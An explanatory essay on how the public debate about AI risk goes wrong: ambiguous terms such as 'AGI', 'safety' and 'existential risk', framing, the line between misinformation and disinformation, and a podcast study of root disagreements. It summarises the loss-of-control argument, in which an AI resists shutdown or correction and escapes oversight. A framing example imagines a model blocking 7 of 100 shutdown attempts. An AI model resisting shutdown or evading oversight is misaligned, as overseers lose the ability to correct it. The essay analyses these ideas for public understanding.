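# Confusion and disinformation in the public debate about AI risk

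## What the debate is about and how a public argument goes wrong

The public debate about AI risk is about whether AI could do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or even cause human extinction, and what companies and governments should do about it. Scientists, executives, campaigners, journalists and politicians all take part, and in 2026 it became an election issue in the US. Much of the debate goes badly. People use the same words to mean different things, cite experiments they only half understand, and accuse their opponents of lying for money.

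### The claim and the replies

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" come up constantly in the debate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly all domains. Most fears about these systems, and about weaker ones on the way to them, concern misuse or loss of control.

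Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do mass harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that combines expert knowledge about deadly pathogens, allowing a small group or even one person to make a biological weapon. It also cites a 2022 experiment with a system built to design medicines. When the researchers had it look for poisons instead, it generated thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones. Turning a design into a weapon is still difficult, but it is hard to assess how much protection that difficulty gives.

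Loss of control is the stranger idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or never. The usual argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from the difficulty of stating exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The next step is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, so a capable system might resist shutdown or correction whatever its task. If it could also improve its own design, its abilities might soon far exceed ours, and people who then noticed the mistake in its goal would be unable to stop it.

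A person can reject the argument at any of these steps. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require a system with the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance, such as one with access to cloud computing or a power grid. They judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the ability but were improving in the relevant skills. Their evidence stops in December 2025 and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly.

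Many people call these dangers existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Some give a "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often without saying which catastrophe or by when. Work to prevent harm from AI is called AI safety, although some people use that term only for work to prevent catastrophe.

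The most common reply is that such AI is far off or impossible. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on the factual assumptions behind AI policy, compares two forecasts from 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and a half of a percentage point to annual US growth. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, gave a 15% chance that an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output, would exist by 2030. People whose forecasts differ this much will find each other's policies baffling. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, which weakens the claim that such AI is far off more than it weakens the other replies.

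Others accept that very capable AI may come but expect people to keep control of it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed the podcast's interviews for the reasoning behind each guest's opinions. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. He argues that if a hostile AI tries to manipulate you, your own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email.

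A third reply is that present harms matter more. These are the damage AI already does, or is said to do, through bias, fraud, job loss and surveillance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that dwelling on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She also called the threat very unlikely, but that is a separate claim, since someone could think the danger is real and still want attention to go elsewhere.

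### Who takes part

Writers often divide the debate into three factions. For example, *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, distinguishes existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars. That leaves out companies and governments, which have their own interests, and has no obvious place for people who mainly doubt that the technology will do what its makers promise. A slightly longer list is more useful for following the news.

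| Group | What its members mostly argue | Some names |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worried about catastrophe | Advanced AI may escape control or help people kill on a large scale, so slow down, or at least test and regulate | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Researchers of present harms | Biased and intrusive systems are hurting people now | Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, the AI Now Institute |
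| Sceptics of the technology | AI will change the world more slowly than enthusiasts and alarmists expect | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
| Advocates of fast development | Delay costs lives and discoveries, and safety rules protect big firms from small ones | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
| AI companies | Divided: some executives warn of extinction, others call such talk speculative | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
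| Governments | They want the industry and a lead over rivals, and disagree about regulation | The White House, US states, the UK, India |

The labels people use for one another fit this list loosely. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe, and an "accelerationist" wants development to go faster. When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the British magazine Prospect described the affair as an apparent clash between the two groups.

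Many people fit none of the groups, or fit several. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* gives the example of Yudkowsky, who wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible around 1998. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor who gave them their first major funding, and he now wants development shut down. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work and so a participant in the debate.) Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a "normal" technology, yet Narayanan was a senior adviser to the international safety report and Kapoor was one of its writers. The essay *AI Doomer Doublethink* is by a self-described sceptic who argues almost entirely from harms AI is already causing, such as faulty facial recognition and invented court cases.

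Party isn't a good guide to where someone stands on AI either. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* identifies three camps on the American right, one of which is religious, populist and deeply suspicious of the industry. Nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", but Justen points out that people use the phrase to argue both for and against selling China advanced chips.

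In the 2010s most of this argument took place among specialists, on forums such as LessWrong, a site about reasoning and AI, and in books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments met to discuss the subject at Bletchley Park that November, then in Seoul, Paris and, in 2026, India. In July 2025 US senators voted 99 to 1 against a measure to punish states that regulate AI, which both the populist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren opposed. That December President Trump signed an order directing the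 Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026. The same month a researcher resigned with a public warning, and in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* the conservative columnist Hanson (2026) accused Democrats of seizing on it six weeks before the midterm elections.

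### Five ways the argument goes wrong

A **verbal dispute** is a disagreement that disappears once both sides say what they mean by a word. For example, two guests on a radio programme might agree about what the latest AI systems can and cannot do but disagree about whether AGI has arrived. One uses "AGI" for a system that passes professional exams and writes working software, while the other keeps the term for one that could do any desk job unaided for a year.

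In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a stricter version, in which the quarrel over a sentence must arise wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some term in it. His model case, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the meaning is settled, there is nothing left to argue about. Chalmers adds that a quarrel over a word can still matter, as when a contract depends on it, or when the word, like "torture", carries a judgement. If the two radio guests ran companies whose partnership ended on the day AGI arrived, they could not ignore the question.

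The opposite mistake is to treat a **real disagreement as a verbal one**. Suppose two engineers are arguing about whether people could control a superintelligence, and a moderator suggests that they mean different things by "control". They agree to define it as "able to switch it off within an hour", but they still disagree, because one of them expects that the system would have copied itself elsewhere by then. Koçak and colleagues found something similar when they compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who likens permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and defining their terms will not settle that. Chalmers notes that the same sentence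 can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another, depending on what each pair already agrees about, so the sentence alone is not enough to tell which kind of dispute it is.

**Framing** is choosing which parts of a subject to stress, which makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. It doesn't require saying anything false. For example, if engineers try to shut down an AI model 100 times and the model blocks 7 of the attempts, one newspaper might run the headline "AI blocks its own shutdown in lab tests" and another "AI accepts shutdown in 93 of 100 tests". Both are accurate, but they will leave readers with very different feelings. Some framing is unavoidable because an article has to lead with something, so whether it is a fault is a matter of degree. If the engineers had told the model to finish its task no matter what, and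 neither newspaper mentions this, readers may form a false belief even though everything they read was true.

**Misinformation** is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the speaker believes it. A teacher spreads misinformation by skimming the more alarming article and telling a class that an AI system broke out of a laboratory last week, when no such thing happened, even though the teacher believes it. The *Chicago Tribune* also spread misinformation in 1948, when it mistakenly printed the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman". *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) uses that headline to distinguish honest mistakes from deception. Misinformation about superintelligence, the subject of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, is a difficult case because superintelligence does not exist yet.

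Now suppose a lobbyist for the model's maker has read the engineers' results and tells a committee of legislators that the model has never blocked a shutdown. The lobbyist is spreading **disinformation**, a claim that the speaker knows is false or misleading. A campaigner who knowingly changed the 7 to 70 would also be spreading disinformation.

### Why disinformation is the hardest to show

The lobbyist example is clear only because we know what the lobbyist had read. In real cases, an accuser has to show that the claim was false and, separately, that the speaker knew it was false.

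It is harder to show that a claim is false in this debate than in most public arguments, because so many claims about AI risk are forecasts. Nobody can yet show that "AI will never threaten humanity" or "AI will kill us all" is false, and a speaker cannot know that either is false in the way the lobbyist knew about the tests. But people can still lie about the present, including what a test found, what a company has measured, or what they themselves expect to happen.

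It is harder still to establish what a speaker knew and intended. El Mawas, in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, examines a widely used definition by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, on which disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. During the 2017 French election, a fraudulent article claimed that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron. Its source may have meant to harm Macron, to help Marine Le Pen, or to save France from a president the source thought unfit. El Mawas writes that intentions are "almost always opaque". Disinformation is easier to identify, though still not easy, if the definition leaves out harm and requires only that the source knew the claim was false. But Fallis objects that this definition is too broad, because it includes satirical newspapers, whose writers know their stories are false. The definition must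 also require that the speaker is trying to mislead.

Evidence that a speaker knew a claim was false could include an internal memo, test results that the speaker demonstrably received, or a private statement that contradicts the public one. A salary is not enough by itself, because many people find work saying what they already think.

El Mawas describes a conflict between two duties. An accusation of deliberate deception has moral and perhaps legal consequences, so the accuser owes it to the accused to check the evidence with some care. Meanwhile, the false claim is spreading and somebody ought to answer it. El Mawas proposes treating the content of the claim separately from the act of spreading it. For example, one can correct a lobbyist's false statement today and wait for documents before judging what the lobbyist knew.

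Payment also matters because it can mislead people about who is behind a message, even when the message is true. Suppose a popular schoolteacher posts a video accurately reporting that an AI tutor raised reading scores in a trial, but doesn't mention that a trade association wrote the script and paid for the video. Viewers who take this for a teacher's independent opinion are wrong about where the message comes from. If the association hires 200 teachers in this way, so that its campaign looks like spontaneous enthusiasm, it is astroturfing. In its guidance, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks for disclosure of any connection between endorser and marketer that would affect how people evaluate an endorsement. The guidance concerns product marketing, but the reason for it applies just as well to a message about a proposed law.

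François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) accounts for such cases by treating manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content separately. The association's behaviour is deceptive even though the hired teachers' content is fine.

Any charge of disinformation therefore raises three separate questions: whether the claim is false or misleading, whether the speaker knew, and whether the source was hidden. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. The teacher who misread the newspaper said something false, but in good faith and openly. The lobbyist lied but disclosed a real name and employer. The teacher with the video told the truth but concealed a sponsor. Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. An accuser who produces a record of the payment hasn't shown whether the claim was false or what the speaker believed.

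## The case that people use the same words for different things

One explanation for the confusion is that people in the debate often use the same words to mean different things. *"Risk" vs. "Risk" vs. "Risk"*, an essay about a tool for standardising the vocabulary of AI policy, imagines someone telling a congressional hearing that AI needs stronger oversight. Everyone nods, but people who fear extinction are thinking of a kill switch, advocates of fast development are thinking of a check of the system's logs after launch, and critics of the industry's power want the affected communities to decide. If the legislators then pass a law, they will find out later that they never agreed on what it should do.

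Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. It may be worse than a verbal dispute, because people who think they agree have no reason to ask what anyone meant. The hearing is invented, but Keller (2024) has a similar worry about real hearings. In *Beyond the Buzz*, he writes that words such as "AGI" mean one thing to researchers and another to the public, and that politicians repeat them without always having time to check.

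The tool's maker gives a technical word separate senses only if several camps use it and mean measurably different things by it. The words below qualified, but "compute", meaning computing power, didn't, because everyone meant roughly the same thing by it.

### Risk, harm and safety

A harm is damage that has happened, while a risk is the possibility of damage. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, looked at several published lists of AI risks and harms and found the two mixed up. A Microsoft list of harms includes "inadequate fail-safes", a weakness that might lead to harm. A paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch counts security breaches as harms, though a breach doesn't always hurt anyone. Pownall and Kanayama make a similar mistake when they define risks as bad effects that "will occur".

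They argue that the confusion helps companies avoid responsibility. Suppose a hiring program has already rejected thousands of qualified women, and its maker promises to "manage the risk of bias". The promise sounds responsible, but it covers only future applicants. It doesn't address the complaints of the women already rejected, who may have a claim for compensation.

People also use "risk" without saying what it is a risk of. Someone worried about extinction may say "the risk is too high" to argue for slowing down. An advocate of fast development may say the same thing about falling behind a competitor, to argue for speeding up.

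Specialists use "safety" more narrowly than other people do. The journalist Karen Hao explained the difference in Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024). Most people would expect a safe AI system to respect their privacy and treat them fairly. By Hao's account, the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explicitly set such things aside and used "safety" to mean stopping AI from going rogue. Her interviewer described the paper more mildly, as a study of systems that behave in unintended ways, which would include a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. On either description, a company can truthfully announce that it spends heavily on safety while its customers wrongly assume that some of the money protects their privacy. Hao fears that regulators will write the industry's meaning into law.

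The same confusion could also work against people who worry about losing control of AI. A minister who has funded an "AI safety" programme that tests hiring software for bias might believe that the government has dealt with that risk.

### Existential and catastrophic

Swoboda and colleagues found terms used loosely on both sides of the debate about existential risk from AI. Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* criticises the attention paid to existential risk, but moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without separating them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. On the worried side, Yoshua Bengio's 2023 article "AI and Catastrophic Risk" seems to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. A long overview of catastrophic AI risks by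 Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. Swoboda and colleagues also report that Joseph Carlsmith wrote a paper on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk without defining existential risk. These examples are not a representative sample, so they don't show how often either side does this.

The two words cover very different events. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but about eight billion people would survive it. Proving that AI could never exterminate humanity would not rule out such a pandemic. "Long-term" adds another confusion because it describes when something happens, not how bad it is, and an existential disaster could happen soon.

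Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, since that is what the current debate is mostly about. Philosophers have often used the term more widely. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. The narrow meaning is clearer because people are unlikely to disagree about whether humanity is extinct, whereas their views on whether a society is a dystopia depend on what they think makes life worth living.

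The main objection is that the narrow definition leaves out permanent disempowerment. If AI systems took over every government and army, kept everyone well fed, and never again let people decide anything important, the narrow definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because nobody would have died. Yet many people who worry about AI fear something close to this. The argument for loss of control, as Swoboda and colleagues themselves reconstruct it, ends with people unable to regain control of a hostile superintelligence. Extinction would take a further step, which someone could reject while accepting the whole argument.

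The proposal can still work despite the objection if people give permanent disempowerment a separate name and keep estimating how likely it is. Otherwise, someone who hears that the existential risk is 2% may not realise that the speaker thinks permanent disempowerment is ten times as likely.

### AGI

Researchers adopted the term "AGI" because "AI" had become too vague. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people hesitate to call the newest models AGI, recounts that by about 2000 people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. Some researchers who were writing a book about machines with broad abilities wanted a different name. They rejected "Real AI", and then Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the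 phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed.)

The new term is now about as vague as the old one. OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That may be definite enough for a mission statement, but not for OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the history of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that The Information, a technology news site, reported on in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. On that definition, a narrow but very lucrative system could count as AGI. In October 2025 the companies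 added a panel of independent experts to verify any announcement by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. The Decoder reports that their new deal of April 2026 has no AGI clause.

Psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated the subject without it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, adapts tests that psychologists use on people, and weights the abilities equally. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

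*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores in this way, because strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no capacity to form new memories would score 90%, although a person in that condition could hold very few jobs. "57%" is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains, although the objection doesn't mean that Hendrycks and colleagues would declare AGI too early, since they require 100%.

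A fourth definition is much easier to satisfy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Musser also points out that generality is separate from skill, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good.

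OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the answer to whether it is AGI depends on which of these definitions one picks.

| Definition | What counts as AGI | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | Can do an open-ended range of tasks without specific training | Passes, as earlier chatbots did |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Works autonomously and beats people at most economically valuable work | Falls short on the evidence at its release |
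| OpenAI and Microsoft's contract, as reported in 2024 | Can generate about $100 billion in profit | The clause ended before its release |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Full marks on ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably fails on memory |

The evidence on whether Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI comes from tests that resemble office work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article about what would count as AGI arriving, reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. Huxiu adds that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. These results don't prove that Astra fails the charter's definition, because no set of tests covers most of the economy. But Bauschard (2026), in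 *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, is right that the public evidence didn't show that Astra met it.

Huxiu reports that Astra invents useful notation while solving an unfamiliar puzzle and then discards it, so Astra can't build on that notation in the next task. This suggests Astra would still lose marks for memory on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, though the puzzle is a different test.

Even on a single test, a system's score can depend on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games without being told the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which lets the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but declined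 to call it AGI.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several such definitions and finds that some measure performance, some the replacement of workers, and others the speed of learning. He writes that in the 2023 dispute over a claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. This is one of the clearest examples in the AI debate of a disagreement about the meaning of a word.

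This confusion makes the warnings harder to judge. Suppose a researcher says that AGI could escape human control, and by "AGI" means a system that can do any job better than people can. A reader who has heard that AGI arrived in 2023 sees that no AI has escaped human control and concludes that the researcher was wrong, although the warning was about a different kind of system.

### Superintelligence

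Fortune (2026) describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than all humans combined", a far higher standard than Bostrom's, which requires only that it greatly outperform humans in nearly all domains. A system might be better at physics than any physicist and better at strategy than any general, and still lose to thousands of people working together with the resources of several governments. Someone who says that humanity could control a superintelligence may be thinking of a system like that, while someone who disagrees may be thinking of one that could defeat all of humanity working together.

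Many people also use "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, as Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser, and some use it when they wonder whether a machine is conscious. Companies have added to the confusion by using "superintelligence" as a label. In January 2026, Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) described Alexandr Wang as Meta's superintelligence leader, though no one had built a superintelligence.

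### p(doom)

People who give the same probability can disagree as much as people who use the same word. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, and a 60% chance of human extinction if they do. She multiplies the two and gives her p(doom) as 6%. Ben puts the same two chances at 90% and 7%, which multiply to 6.3%, so he also says about 6%. They would seem to agree on a panel, though they disagree about both forecasts.

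If a laboratory then announced that it had built a superintelligence, and both believed it, Ana's number would jump to 60% and Ben's would rise only to 7%. Even before the announcement, they would probably favor different policies. Ana might see little need to act until there were signs that superintelligence was possible after all, and then want it banned at once. Ben expects it to arrive whatever happens and thinks people would very probably survive it, so he might prefer to spend money on making it safer.

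People who agree can also give different numbers. Carla shares all of Ana's forecasts, and both think that, if someone builds superintelligence, there is a further 30% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Carla counts that as doom and Ana doesn't, so Carla's figure is 90% of 10%, or 9%. A newspaper could report that Carla is 50% more worried than Ana, even though they expect the same things to happen.

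The date causes the same problem, since 6% by 2035 and 6% by 2200 are very different forecasts. Ana, Ben and Carla also haven't counted disasters that don't involve superintelligence, such as a pandemic someone engineers with the help of a weaker system.

### How to tell whether anything is left to argue about

Chalmers has a test for verbal disputes, which he calls the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the word that is causing trouble and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. If they find one, and that disagreement was part of the original one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. For example, two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about if they can't use the word "planet", but lawyers at a murder trial who can't use the word "murderer" will still disagree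 about who held the knife.

It isn't always obvious whether the remaining disagreement was part of the original one. As a rough check, Chalmers suggests asking whether settling the new question, either way, would also settle the old one. The test can fail for very basic concepts, such as moral goodness, because there may be no other words for the disagreement, but "AGI" isn't that basic. When people argue about what something is, Chalmers also suggests giving each side's definition its own label. For example, AGI₁ could be a system that meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, and AGI₂ one that matches a well-educated adult. One could then ask what the two sides disagree about.

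Yudkowsky gave similar advice on the forums in 2008, in *Taboo Your Words*, which takes its name from a party game in which players must describe a thing without using the obvious words. His example is the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in somebody's head, so without the word "sound" they have nothing to disagree about. He is warier of new labels than Chalmers, and advises people to avoid the word and its synonyms altogether and describe what they expect to see. He also guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would predict AI within thirty years and congratulate one another on their agreement, until someone made them say what they expected without using the term.

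The test works well on a public dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder reported that, around the end of 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS", because human intelligence only appears to be general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to Webull, he argued that the brain could in theory learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. He noted that people evolved to hunt and gather and went on to invent chess and modern engineering. He also accepted that every real system is specialised to some degree.

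Stated without the word "general", LeCun's claim is that people are very good at a fairly narrow range of things, because the brain is built to be efficient at those. Hassabis's claim is that people can learn a great many things they didn't evolve to do, and could in principle learn far more. Both claims can be true, and Hassabis had already conceded part of LeCun's. LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely semantic, which seems right, and that he objected to people using "general" to mean "human-level".

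The two men do have a related, substantive disagreement about how much of the current approach to AI will survive. LeCun doesn't believe that making language models larger will lead to AGI or superintelligence. According to Fortune, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, and that it might take "one or two more breakthroughs". But if they settled that disagreement, they could still disagree about whether to call human intelligence general, so by Chalmers's check it wasn't part of their quarrel on X. Anyone who took sides in that quarrel learned very little about when powerful AI will arrive. Finding out how much of the wider debate is like this would require a count of many disagreements.

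### When vagueness is useful

Some people suspect that speakers keep these words vague on purpose. Hao thinks companies benefit from the two meanings of "safety", and Pownall and Kanayama think companies talk about risks to avoid talking about harms. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever decides what "AGI" means also decides when it has arrived, and that decision can move share prices and bring regulations into force.

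But a word can be vague without anyone planning it. Aguilera Briones himself compares "AGI" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These terms, often from politics or art, both describe a thing and praise or criticise it, so competent speakers go on disagreeing about how to apply them. Showing that a word is vague and that the speaker benefits is therefore not enough to show that the vagueness is deliberate. Better evidence would be that the speaker switches between precise and vague language depending on which is to their advantage, or gives one meaning to investors and another to regulators. An internal document recommending the vague version would be stronger evidence still.

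OpenAI's use of "AGI" is part of this evidence. The company had a definition for its investors that included a dollar figure, while the public had only the one in its charter. At the launch of Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." When one of them asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI thus got publicity without making a claim that anyone could check. Siegler concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said much the same, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

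There are also innocent explanations. Contracts need exact terms and mission statements often don't have them, so having two definitions isn't suspicious in itself. Brockman also told the same briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to hide how vague it is. Huxiu reports three different answers from three OpenAI executives about how close the company was to AGI: before the end of the year, 80% of the way there, and Brockman's spiritual concept. A deliberate campaign of ambiguity would probably have produced more consistent answers. The record shows that the vagueness was convenient for OpenAI and that the company could be precise when it had to be, but not that anyone kept the word vague on purpose.

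People who warn about AI can come under the same suspicion. A campaigner might tell a rally that AI is an existential threat and later tell a sceptical interviewer that this only meant serious disruption. Comparing what the campaigner tells different audiences would be a good check. The loose usage that Swoboda and colleagues found isn't enough to show that someone is shifting meanings on purpose, because a careless writer would produce it too. In both cases it helps to ask the speaker to restate the claim without the disputed word. Someone who was merely careless can usually do this, so repeated refusal is a reason for suspicion.

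## The case that the disagreement is about substance

The opposing explanation is that the two sides mostly understand each other and disagree about what AI will do. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* makes this case even for disputes that seem to be about values. Two people who care equally about human life can still disagree about costly safety rules if their forecasts are as far apart as Cowen's and Christiano's. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* instead treats the dispute as one about values when it lists "existential risk" among its enemies, as if people who want regulation cared too much about safety.

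They may also disagree about how much warning people would get. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because he thought the risks it addressed were almost entirely speculative. His objection makes sense if clear evidence of danger will arrive well before any disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander compared it to having no nuclear safety rules because no plant had melted down yet.

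It is easy to find examples like these for either explanation. A count of many disagreements is better evidence, and Koçak and colleagues have made one.

### Counting the disagreements

They used language models to sort the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews usually last two or three hours. The collection runs from April 2018 to March 2026 and covers episodes 1 to 493, except for two that were unavailable. It yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises that the guests gave for them. Each premise belongs to one of five types:

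- A **definition** says what a word covers. Andreessen argued that claims nobody can test are religious speculation and not science.
- A **factual** premise is about the present or the past. Yampolskiy pointed out that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- A **forecast** says what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- A **causal** premise says what leads to what. The investor Ray Dalio said that automation widens gaps in wealth.
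- A **value judgement** says what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that he prefers real human interaction to the AI kind.

People often leave premises unstated when they argue, so the models also filled in the ones an argument needed. Yampolskiy, for example, said that keeping AI safe forever would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one added premise.

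Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person. For each pair, they checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the particular claims that conflicted and picked out the "roots", the disagreements that didn't depend on any other.

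On existential risk, 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones made 9,182 pairs, and the conclusions actually conflicted in 82.0% of them. Koçak and colleagues made the same comparison for AI's effects on jobs and on human relationships.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs with conflicting conclusions | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
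| **Root disagreements about:** | | | |
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

Definitions make up only 4.0% of the roots of disagreement on existential risk, though they should make up a large share if confusion about words were the main problem. About two-thirds of the roots are about causes and forecasts. The guests often talked about facts (38.6% of the premises in these arguments were factual) but were much less likely to disagree about them.

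Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models extracted from thirty of the summaries. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they found some that the models had missed. After the researchers improved the system, the students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. That is a good result, although the second round used the same thirty summaries.

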